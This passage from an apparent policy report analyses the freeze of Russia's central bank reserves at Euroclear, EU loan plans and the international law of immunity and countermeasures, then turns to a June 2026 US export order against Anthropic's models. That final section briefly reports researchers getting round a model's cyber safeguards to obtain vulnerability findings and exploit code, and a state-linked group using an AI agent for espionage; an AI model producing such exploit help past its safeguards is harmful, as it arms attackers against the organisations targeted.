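These conditions resemble a release trigger, but the member states decide whether Russia has met them and would then have to amend the regulation, on a proposal from the Commission. The conditions are also much vaguer than the trigger in the London escrow of 1981, since reasonable people could disagree for years about how much reparation is enough.

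The regulation's preamble also contains a legal argument for using the money. It states that the cash on custodians' balance sheets does not belong to Russia's central bank and is not a sovereign asset. On this view the central bank owns only a claim against Euroclear, and the regulation leaves that claim intact.

Euroclear describes its accounts in much the same way, but it fears that a claim against it would remain after the cash is gone. The preamble makes it easier to deny that the EU is taking Russian property, but it does not protect Euroclear.

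### The summit of December 2025

Mette Frederiksen, the prime minister of Denmark, which held the EU's rotating presidency, warned before the summit that the other governments could outvote Belgium. De Wever had phoned his colleagues on 11 December and already knew he had enough support to block a vote. Luxembourg, Greece and Portugal had urged caution. Many others had stayed silent, which the Commission apparently took as agreement.

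At the summit on 18 December, Belgian officials proposed amendments that would spread Belgium's risks across all the member states. They expected the Commission to refuse, but it accepted most of the amendments, including a full guarantee for Belgium. Only the word "uncapped" remained in brackets, a sign that negotiators had not agreed on it.

The draft reached the leaders at about 10 p.m. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, objected that her parliament would never approve a guarantee without a limit. President Emmanuel Macron of France, where banks held about €18 billion of frozen Russian assets, then turned against the plan too. Other leaders worried that Russia would retaliate against their countries' companies in Russia.

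Supporters of the loan had told Belgium for months that the risks were small. When Belgium asked them to bear those risks without a limit, enough of them refused that the plan failed. Their refusal makes Belgium's look less unreasonable. It doesn't prove that they expected large losses, since a parliament can reject a €185 billion liability even if it is unlikely to come due.

Costa had quietly prepared an alternative, and the leaders agreed on it within a few hours. The EU would borrow €90 billion from investors and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would not have to contribute.

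| | G7 loans, 2024 | Reparations loan, rejected | EU loan, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount for Ukraine | €45 billion | €140 billion | €90 billion |
| Source of the cash | The lending governments | Euroclear's balances | Investors who buy EU bonds |
| Expected repayment | From the levy on Euroclear's profits | From Russian reparations | From Russian reparations |
| What happens to Euroclear's cash | It stays at Euroclear | The EU takes it in exchange for debt | It stays at Euroclear, but the EU may use it later |

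Balliauw's view that the EU could have avoided the whole dispute by choosing a common loan from the start is a little generous to the Belgian side. The Commission had predicted that Hungary would veto such a loan. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán let it through at the summit, but Hungary later blocked the EU budget change that the loan required. Orbán gave way only on 23 April 2026, after he had lost an election and Russian oil could again flow to Hungary through a pipeline in Ukraine.

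### The central bank's cases in Luxembourg

Russia's central bank has challenged both decisions in the EU's General Court, where it can expect a more independent hearing than Euroclear had in Moscow. In its first case, T-150/26, the bank asks the court to annul Regulation 2025/2600, arguing that the ban violates its property rights, access to justice and sovereign immunity. It also argues that the EU should have used Article 215, the treaty's usual basis for sanctions, which the bank says requires unanimity (O'Kane, 2026, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*).

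The Russian central bank's second case concerns the EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine. Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* reports that, under a regulation of 24 February 2026, Ukraine repays the loan only once it receives reparations from Russia, and the EU reserves the right to draw on the frozen assets in the meantime. The bank filed the case on 22 May, according to Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia challenges in EU court regulation* (2026). It objects that the EU is treating the bank's reserves as part of the financial support for another country.

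Neither case had led to a published judgment by early December 2026. The first matters more to other depositors because it will test whether a majority of member states can freeze a central bank's reserves indefinitely by calling the freeze an economic emergency measure. The second may be premature because the EU has not yet used any of the balances to repay the loan.

### A new custodian owned by the EU

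Reuters commentator Hugo Dixon, sovereign debt law specialist Lee Buchheit and former Biden adviser Daleep Singh concluded that the money would stay unusable while it was at Euroclear. In February 2026 Dixon and colleagues proposed moving the central bank's account, with both the cash and the debt, to a new custodian under EU control. Russian state accounts elsewhere in the EU would follow.

The EU would do this by amending Regulation 2025/2600, again by qualified majority. The custodian would not have to be a company, so it would not need a home country or the capital that a bank must hold. Russia would remain the beneficial owner. The EU could decide later whether to use the money, which the three think could fund Ukraine for up to four years.

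Dixon and colleagues see little legal risk for Belgium, because it would be obeying EU law. When Spain wound up the failing bank Banco Popular, Mexican investors sued it under an investment treaty. Dixon and colleagues say that case established that the EU, not Spain, was liable for a measure Spain had to carry out. They would still have the EU compensate Belgium if they turned out to be wrong. They also want Europe to act before the United States does. President Trump's original peace plan would have used the Russian assets to rebuild Ukraine and given half of the profits to the United States.

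The proposal addresses one of Euroclear's objections to the reparations loan. Under the loan, Euroclear would have lost its cash but kept its debt. Under this proposal, both would leave its balance sheet, which would shrink by about four-fifths, and Euroclear would not depend on the EU repaying it on time.

A debtor normally needs its creditor's consent to transfer a debt to someone else. The EU can override that rule in its own courts, but a court in Moscow or Kazakhstan may still hold that Euroclear owes the money, and the Moscow award of May 2026 already requires Euroclear to pay. The Banco Popular case doesn't help with this, because it concerned a state's liability under a treaty, not a custodian's liability to its depositor. Euroclear's clients would also still have property in Russia that bailiffs could seize.

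A week before the December summit, Karel Lannoo of the Centre for European Policy Studies argued for a more cautious alternative in *Why a revenue-based special purpose vehicle (SPV) is the best way* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2025). A special purpose vehicle, a legal entity with a single task, would hold the Russian assets and use only their income, now about €4 billion a year, to back bonds. The European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, would guarantee the bonds, so member states would not have to approve guarantees of their own.

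€4 billion a year could repay about €60 billion of bonds over 20 years at an interest rate of 3 per cent. The €210 billion would stay intact for Russia or for reparations. But the levy on the same income is already repaying the G7 loans, so the new bonds would compete with them for that income. The Commission warned in a 2025 options paper that a vehicle issuing such bonds would pay more to borrow than the EU does.

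Euroclear and Belgium fought the reparations loan because they would have borne the losses, and their resistance stopped it. Moving the Euroclear balances to an EU-owned custodian would remove that resistance. The EU would control the new custodian, write its rules and want to spend the money, so nobody involved would have much reason to refuse. An escrow holder for AI model weights would likewise have little reason to refuse its host government if that government owned it.

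### The campaign of autumn 2026

On 24 August 2026 a senior EU official said that member states did not want to reopen the question of using the Euroclear balances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026). Ukraine had just raised it again with Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot. The €90 billion loan was meant to cover only two-thirds of Ukraine's needs for 2026 and 2027, and Ukrainian officials feared that it would run out before other countries provided the rest.

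By the end of that week the debate had resumed, according to Euronews' *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets* (2026). In September Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland led a push to use the assets, with support from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Ukraine's finance minister, Sergii Marchenko, favoured moving them to an EU custodian because all 27 member states would then share the responsibility. Liboreiro reported that Belgian officials admitted a new custodian could remove some of their objections, but Prévot said publicly that Belgium's reasons had not "magically disappeared".

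In October the Commission was looking for another €70 billion for Ukraine without using the Russian assets, according to Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. On 21 October De Wever told the Belgian parliament he was certain the Commission would not propose any new operation involving those assets (The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026)).

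Members of the European Parliament continued to press for the transfer. La Lettre's *Avoirs russes gelés* (2026) reported that two French members, Nathalie Loiseau and Jean-Marc Germain, were among those who signed a letter to von der Leyen on 12 November calling for it. They support The Russian Transfer, the campaign that Dixon, Buchheit and Singh lead.

Urbain told Le Soir that there was still no miracle solution. She said that even moving the debt along with the cash would not fully protect Euroclear legally, because Russia's central bank could reject the transfer and demand its money from Euroclear anyway. InoSMI, a Russian state-owned translation site, republished the interview on 13 November, and the Ukrainian news agency UNN also reported her warnings.

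Urbain therefore wants guarantees from EU governments even if Euroclear no longer has the account. The guarantees would have to last until the war or Euroclear's obligation to the central bank ends. The proposal thus has much the same problem that caused the reparations loan to fail. A new custodian might reduce the likely losses, but some government would still have to promise to cover a very large loss.

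### Have investors left?

Euroclear and the ECB have also warned that using the money would scare other investors away from Europe. Urbain said in October 2025 that clients were asking almost every week how future sanctions might affect their own assets. In her Le Soir interview, she said investors had followed the loan debate and wondered whether Europe still respected the rule of law. She has an obvious interest in stressing this risk, but she also hears from the clients who would leave.

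So far Euroclear's business shows no sign of it. In March 2024, shortly before the levy, Euroclear held just over €38 trillion for its clients. Euroclear's *Technological competitiveness and economic sovereignty*, which followed a hearing in December 2025, put the total at €41 trillion, and by mid-2026 it was more than €45 trillion.

These totals are a crude test because they rise with share and bond prices even if nobody deposits anything new. They would also change little if only the most worried clients left. If a few central banks had withdrawn a combined €100 billion, the total would have fallen by only about 0.2 per cent.

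The euro made up about 20 per cent of the world's disclosed foreign exchange reserves at the end of 2021, before the freeze, according to the International Monetary Fund. Its share was still about 20 per cent three years later, after the levy and the G7 loans. Central banks as a group had not abandoned the euro, though some may have sold their euros while others bought more.

Gold purchases are less reassuring. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade. The increase may partly reflect the freeze, since a state that distrusts both Europe and the United States has few other reserve assets to choose from. But the increase began two years before the levy, and fear of sanctions can't explain all of it. Poland's central bank bought the most gold in 2024, and its government was among those pressing to use Russia's money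 in 2026.

This evidence covers a freeze and a levy on profits, since the EU has not yet spent the balances. Some depositors may react differently if it does. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell European bonds if the G7 seized Russia's assets. The Saudi finance ministry denied making any threat. Saudi Arabia had not publicly objected in the same way to the freeze, then more than two years old.

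## What international law allows: freezing, seizure by courts and confiscation

Russia's central bank wants the EU's General Court to annul the freeze, partly on grounds of immunity, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. International law protects central banks well against courts and private creditors. But governments have imposed all the major freezes since 1979 without going through a court, and lawyers disagree about whether immunity restricts freezes imposed this way.

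### Immunity from courts

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* (2004) contains the most complete set of rules. It covers only what one country's courts may do to another country or its property, and it defines a court as any body that exercises judicial functions.

Suppose again that a construction company claims $30 million from a foreign state for building a harbour. Under Article 18, the company cannot attach the state's property before it has a judgment, unless the state has consented or has set the property aside for the claim. Once the company has won, Article 19 also lets it collect from property that the state uses commercially, if the property is in the country where the court sits and has a connection with the entity that the company sued. Article 21 excludes central bank property from this commercial exception,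 so the company can collect from the reserves only if the state has consented or has set them aside for the claim.

Courts still have to decide what counts as central bank property. Ingrid Brunk's *Central Bank Immunity* (2023) compares rulings from Sweden and the United States. In 2021 Sweden's Supreme Court denied immunity to a Kazakh savings portfolio because its managers were seeking long-term returns rather than supporting monetary or exchange-rate policy. An American court protected an account that Nigeria's central bank used to pay for military equipment and university tuition, because central banks normally act as their government's banker. Brunk concludes that the protection is strong, but that a state can't make an investment immune just by placing it with its central bank.

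The convention is not in force because it needs 30 parties and the United Nations lists 25. The parties include Iran, Iraq and Libya, which have had assets frozen, and France, Japan and Switzerland, which have frozen Russian assets. Belgium, Britain, China and Russia have signed but not ratified it, and the United States has not signed. Courts nevertheless treat parts of the text as customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. Many countries also have their own immunity statutes, but a legislature can write exceptions into these, as Congress did for victims of terrorism.

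### Does immunity restrain governments?

Brunk reads immunity as a limit on judicial power alone. The American directive against Russia's central bank forbids Americans to deal with the bank. No court is involved and nobody is enforcing a judgment, so she thinks immunity does not apply. She adds that governments have frozen the assets of several central banks with few protests about immunity. Japan, for example, froze an estimated $33 billion of Russian reserves. The legal scholar Tom Ruys also thinks that such sanctions fall outside the rules on immunity.

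Van der Horst (2023) takes the opposite view in *Illegal, Unless*, concluding that the freeze violated Russia's immunity and was unlawful unless another rule justified it. The convention focuses on courts, but its preamble leaves customary law to govern matters the text does not regulate, so that focus does not prove that governments are free to do as they like. Like Jean-Marc Thouvenin, Victor Grandaubert and Emanuel Castellarin before him, van der Horst derives a wider rule from the sovereign equality of states. If no state has authority over another, it should not matter whether a judge or a minister tries to exercise it.

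Both sides of the debate over whether state immunity covers executive freezes can cite the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In 2012 it traced immunity to sovereign equality, but it also described the rules as being about the jurisdiction of courts. Ruys argues that immunity can be inspired by sovereign equality without extending as far as that principle does. Brunk objects that if immunity covered executive freezes, many existing sanctions would be illegal under a rule that states never accepted.

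State practice mostly supports Brunk, but less clearly than she suggests. After President Obama froze the assets of Iran's central bank in 2012, Iran complained to the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization that the order violated state immunity. The organisation, which then had 48 member states, passed a resolution condemning sanctions on central banks in similar terms. But Iran's central bank did not plead immunity when it challenged EU sanctions in EU courts. The ICJ might have settled the matter after Australia seized documents in 2013 that Timor-Leste claimed as its own, but the two countries ended the case before a ruling.

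Moiseienko (2023), in *Legal*, a companion piece to van der Horst's article, defends the freeze. The EU often calls the assets "immobilised", on the theory that it only tells banks and depositories not to handle them and so does not touch Russia's property rights. In Verfassungsblog's *Frozen Russian State Assets* (2025), Moiseienko calls this distinction artificial, because an owner can use financial assets only through such institutions. He thinks governments would have a stronger legal argument if they openly justified the freeze as a countermeasure.

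Governments can also get around immunity by changing who may act for the depositor. Britain recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president while Nicolás Maduro controlled the country. When both men's appointees claimed the Venezuelan central bank's assets in London, the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that the government's recognition of Guaidó bound the courts. As in the Afghan case, the state formally kept its property, but the host government decided who could give instructions on the state's behalf.

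### When a countermeasure is lawful

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. For example, if one country closes its airports to a neighbour's airlines in violation of a treaty, the neighbour may suspend the first country's landing rights until it complies, even though the treaty guarantees those rights too.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote down the conditions in 2001 in what became the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). They are not a treaty, but courts and governments use them as a guide to customary law. The main conditions are:

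- **Prior breach:** the target must have violated international law.
- **Purpose:** the measure must aim to induce the target to comply, which includes paying reparation, and not to punish it.
- **Proportionality:** the measure must be in proportion to the injury and the seriousness of the breach.
- **Reversibility:** "as far as possible", the measure must allow the state taking it to resume its own obligations later.

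The state must also call on the target to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent measures to preserve its rights in the meantime.

These rules were designed for a state that has suffered the breach itself. Ukraine clearly qualifies, but it does not hold Russia's reserves. Some obligations, including the ban on aggression, are owed to all states, so any state may demand that Russia stop and pay reparation. The Commission could not agree on whether a state that has not suffered the breach itself may also take countermeasures. Article 54 provides only that the other articles do not affect such a state's right to take "lawful measures", without specifying whether these include countermeasures.

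*Toward A Just and Lawful Peace in Ukraine*, published by Just Security and co-written by Harold Koh, argues that other states may act together against violations as serious as Russia's. It also describes the EU and the United States as specially affected by the war. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, advises Ukraine's foreign ministry, so he is not neutral. But many scholars share his conclusion, including Moiseienko, who acknowledges that decades of debate have produced no consensus.

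### A freeze, a loan and a confiscation

| | Freeze | Loan of the frozen cash | Confiscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior breach | Russia's invasion | Russia's invasion | Russia's invasion |
| Purpose | Russia can regain the money by complying | The same, if the EU can repay | Disputed |
| Proportionality | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met, up to the value of the damage |
| Reversibility | Met, apart from lost income | Depends on guarantees | Disputed |
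| Available to states other than Ukraine | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The condition of a **prior breach** is easy to meet in Russia's case. In March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, and that November the UN General Assembly called on it to make reparation. The condition was also met in 1979, when Iran held American diplomats hostage. The United States was the injured state, so President Carter did not need to rely on any right of third states.

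In the Afghan case, by contrast, President Biden justified his order by citing the humanitarian crisis, not a breach that the Afghan state had to repair. Brunk finds it implausible to defend confiscating the Afghan reserves as a countermeasure. The freeze is also hard to defend that way, so its legality depends largely on her argument that immunity does not restrain the executive.

**Proportionality.** Koh and his co-authors cite an estimate that rebuilding what the war has destroyed in Ukraine would cost $524 billion. Taking all of the roughly $300 billion in frozen reserves would therefore not exceed the damage. Proportionality could become harder to show if the war ended and a tribunal set a much lower figure for the damage.

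A freeze gives Russia a reason to comply, because it can get its money back if it does. PILPG's *Repurposing Frozen Russian Assets* (2023), an analysis by a group of international lawyers, accepts using the assets as leverage for this reason, but concludes that international law probably does not allow states to appropriate them. Moiseienko thinks this objection to appropriation puts too much weight on the word "induce" in the articles on state responsibility, as though they were a statute instead of an attempt to describe custom.

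He is right that the wording alone cannot settle the matter. But the objection is also practical, because a government that has spent all of Russia's money can no longer use the offer of returning it as leverage. Confiscating the reserves in instalments would keep some of that leverage.

A government can lift a freeze at any time. Russia would not recover the income it might have earned in the meantime, but the articles require only that a measure be reversible as far as possible.

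The reparations loan that EU leaders rejected in December 2025 is a closer case. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the loan would be reversible only if Euroclear could repay Russia's central bank on demand as soon as sanctions ended. Without the guarantees that Belgium wanted, nobody was certain to have the money for that repayment, so the guarantees mattered to the loan's legality as well as to Euroclear's survival.

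Peter van Elsuwege, in *Walking a Tightrope* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), considered the loan defensible but on "precarious legal ground". He wrote that foreign courts and arbitrators might not accept the EU's interpretation even if it were correct. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, had made the same point about the risks to his country.

Confiscation is the hardest measure to reconcile with the condition of reversibility. Moiseienko replies that, unlike demolishing a building, taking money can always be reversed by paying it back. Koh and his co-authors compare confiscation to suspending air services, which can resume later even though the cancelled flights never take place. They argue that the reversible step is lifting Russia's immunity, which governments can restore once Russia complies.

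This last argument goes too far, because restoring immunity to an empty account would do little for its owner. Moiseienko's reply is stronger, but under it confiscation is reversible only if some government is willing and able to replace the money. An uncapped guarantee would provide that assurance, but EU governments have already refused to give one for a loan.

### The wider case for and against confiscation

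The best argument for confiscation is that Russia owes Ukraine reparations and refuses to pay, while countries that support Ukraine hold Russian savings. Moiseienko describes confiscation as a way to enforce what may be the largest financial debt between states in modern times, and rejects the Kremlin's description of it as theft. On this view, the confiscated money would reduce what Russia owes.

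Koh and his co-authors add that the 2001 articles list obligations that countermeasures may never affect, such as protecting fundamental human rights, and that state immunity is not on the list. They also argue that if other states may use force to help Ukraine defend itself, those states must also be allowed to take milder steps, such as setting aside Russia's immunity. But the right of self-defence exists to repel an attack, and it does not make every less violent act lawful. Immunity's omission from the list is better evidence, though it shows only that countermeasures can affect immunity, not that they can permanently transfer property.

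There are few precedents for confiscation. Koh and his co-authors mention the Iraqi assets used to compensate victims of the invasion of Kuwait, but the UN Security Council had authorised that scheme. Kamminga (2023) cites a change to Canadian law that permits confiscation, but the laws of one or two countries are weak evidence of a customary rule, which normally requires widespread practice. Kamminga also thinks that American control of the Afghan reserves shows the need for safeguards against abuse.

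Brunk calls the countermeasures argument for confiscating Russia's reserves weak. Hathaway, Mills and Poston find in *War Reparations* that the proposed seizures conflict with sovereign immunity. A Dutch government advisory committee on international law is also sceptical. Supporters of confiscation include Philippa Webb, who wrote a study for the European Parliament, and Dapo Akande, Philippe Sands, Nico Schrijver and Christian Tams, who signed a joint memorandum with Koh. Moiseienko judges that opinion is balanced but leans towards legality. He supports confiscation himself and may overestimate how many agree with him, but neither side can claim that the law is settled.

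Set-off would be a more cautious way to reach a similar result. It lets two parties who owe each other money cancel the smaller debt against the larger one. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Reparations Linked Loan to Ukraine Using Frozen Russian Reserves*, a law firm note, explains how this might work with EU bonds in Russia's blocked account. If Russia had a recognised duty to pay reparations and did not pay, the EU would withhold repayment of the bonds and put the same amount towards Ukraine's award.

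These debts are between different parties, which makes set-off difficult. Russia owes Ukraine, Euroclear owes Russia's central bank, and under the loan the EU would owe Euroclear. Setser points to the same mismatch, since Ukraine has the strongest claim to the money but most of it is in the EU. Ukraine and the EU would need a legal arrangement that joined the debts, and the law firm lists the use of one state's claim against another as security among the open questions. Set-off would still have the advantage over confiscation of waiting until a tribunal or an agreement had established how much Russia owed.

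### The REPO Act and domestic law

A government also needs the power under its own law to confiscate foreign state assets. The power President Bush used to confiscate Iraqi assets in 2003 does not cover Russia's, because the United States is neither fighting Russia nor under attack from it. Congress therefore passed the Rebuilding Economic Prosperity and Opportunity for Ukrainians (REPO) Act in April 2024, which gives the President limited, temporary authority to confiscate Russian state assets at American financial institutions and transfer them to a fund for Ukraine.

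Neither Biden nor Trump is known to have used the Act. Setser estimates that the US Treasury has directly frozen about $5 billion of Russia's reserves, less than 2 per cent of the total frozen worldwide. Using the Act would therefore raise little money for Ukraine, and would set a precedent that other depositors in New York would notice. Koh and his co-authors say the Act's supporters expected European governments to do the same with the much larger sums they held, which has not happened.

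The Act does not make confiscation lawful under international law. But American courts must apply a clear statute even if it conflicts with customary international law, so Russia could not defeat the Act in a New York court merely by proving that confiscation breached its immunity. The US Constitution might not help Russia much either, because a federal appeals court held in 2002, in a case against Libya, that foreign states are not "persons" entitled to due process.

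EU law offers a depositor more protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on property rights only if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate. In 2017, however, the EU's highest court rejected a challenge to EU sanctions by the Russian oil company Rosneft, ruling that they did not interfere disproportionately with its property or business. That case concerned restrictions, so it gives little guidance on whether the EU could permanently take a central bank's money.

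Brunk points out that domestic and international law may require a judicial process before a government takes property. This is a problem for some supporters of confiscation, who want the executive to act alone, partly to avoid immunity. If a court has to approve the transfer, the owner gets a fairer procedure but can also plead immunity in that court.

### Investment treaties

Investment treaties protect foreign investors against expropriation and usually let them take the host government to arbitration. Van Elsuwege notes that if Belgium ended its 1989 treaty with the Soviet Union, the treaty would still protect existing investments for another 15 years.

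Russia's central bank would have trouble using the treaty. Arbitrators have allowed state-owned companies to sue when they acted commercially, as a Chinese construction company did in a case against Yemen. But managing a country's reserves is a sovereign function, which is why the claim for Iran's central bank failed at the ICJ in 2023. Showing that its reserves are sovereign helps a central bank claim immunity, but it also makes the bank look less like an investor.

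Russia could also bring a state-to-state case against Belgium. Koh and his co-authors say the treaty requires diplomatic talks and then up to six months in a joint commission before either government can go to arbitration. According to an expert report described in Kyiv Post's *New Report Finds EU Reparations Loan for Ukraine Carries No Additional Legal*, such a case would probably address only how to interpret the treaty, not compensation. Sanctioned Russian companies and individuals have a better chance of qualifying as investors, but they can claim only for their own losses.

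### Getting to an international court

The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, whether in a treaty, by special agreement or by accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance. Russia has not accepted it in advance, and neither Belgium nor any other host government has a reason to agree to a case now. The 2004 convention would allow disputes to go to arbitration and then to the ICJ, but it is not in force and Russia has not ratified it. Iran and Saudi Arabia joined the convention but opted out of that procedure. Russia also cannot bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights, because it left the Council of Europe in 2022.

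Among the states in the main cases since 1979, only Iran has obtained rulings on its frozen assets from an international court or tribunal. Both times it relied on consent that the United States had given earlier. The Algiers Accords let Iran bring its dispute over the surplus in New York to the tribunal in The Hague, which ordered most of what Iran sought. The 1955 treaty of friendship let Iran bring a case to the ICJ, but did not give the court jurisdiction over the central bank's claim. The United States announced in 2018 that it was ending that treaty, so Iran could not use it against a new freeze.

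The UN Security Council ordered the freezes on Libyan and Iraqi state assets, and no international court can annul the Council's resolutions. Afghanistan would first have to settle who could bring a case on its behalf. A state that relies on an escrow of AI model weights would be better placed if the host government agreed to binding arbitration before anyone deposited the weights, since that government is unlikely to agree after forbidding their release.

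If a depositor reached a court with jurisdiction, it could ask the court to order the host government to end the freeze, return the assets and pay compensation. The host government could defend the freeze as a countermeasure. In Russia's case, Koh and his co-authors expect the EU or Belgium to bring counterclaims over the war, which could be larger than the frozen reserves. A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but Britain, France and the United States could each veto this.

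The most realistic option for Russia's central bank is to sue in the EU's General Court, where it does not need the EU's consent. It can ask the court to annul Regulation 2025/2600, and could win without a ruling on immunity if the judges decide that the EU used the wrong treaty article. But according to *Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis by the Swedish research institute SIEPS, the court would probably keep the regulation's effects in place even if it annulled the regulation on that ground, so the bank's reserves would stay frozen.

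## The June 2026 US export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order is the closest AI counterpart so far to a reserve freeze. It lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

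### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners who would use it for cyber defence. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that the partners included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

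The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the two models "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours but kept its older ones available.

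### The security case

The Commerce Department acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and issued the order only after the company refused. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

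The government had good reason to worry about a bypass. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used one of the company's AI agents to spy on about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If any Fable 5 user could have unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, such a group would have gained a much better tool. Fixing the safeguards later would not have undone the resulting break-ins, which is an argument for acting before the investigation was complete.

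The evidence about this bypass was weaker. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that researchers from Commerce's AI testing centre later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

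Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The government's concerns therefore extended beyond Anthropic, although it ordered Anthropic to comply and only made a request of OpenAI.

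### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, so a foreign engineer at an American power company could regain access before NATO did.

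Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which international partners could use Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence.

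Unlike a frozen bank balance, Fable 5 was different when it became available again. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

To get the order lifted, the company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. It offered officials earlier access to new models and computing power for their own tests. Lutnick's letter reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

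### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has often sent them to American chip companies to restrict sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter to Anthropic.

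Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding such a risk, but it found no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person in every country.

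The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American asset freezes, might not have given Commerce a stronger legal basis for the order. The Act exempts "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it arguable that the models and their answers fall under that exemption.

### Weights, remote access and foreign nationals

Export law fits model weights best because they are, as Rozenshtein puts it, the actual technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to the control list. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. It kept the underlying statute and used it against Anthropic a year later.

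Using a model over the internet is much less clearly an export. Someone in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubted Commerce already had that power.

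Commerce could reply that access can gradually give away the technology. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* answers by comparing models to ordinary software, whose source code programmers can sometimes reconstruct from the version that runs on a computer. The rules still do not treat giving a foreigner that running version inside the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive for a single user, but less so for a company that sends millions of prompts.

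Under the rule on "deemed exports", if an American company gives controlled technology to a French engineer in California who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to France. A control on weights alone would hardly affect Anthropic's customers, but under this rule it could keep the company's foreign researchers from working on the model. Rozenshtein warned that those researchers might include people needed to fix the security problem.

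### What the order would have meant for a deposit abroad

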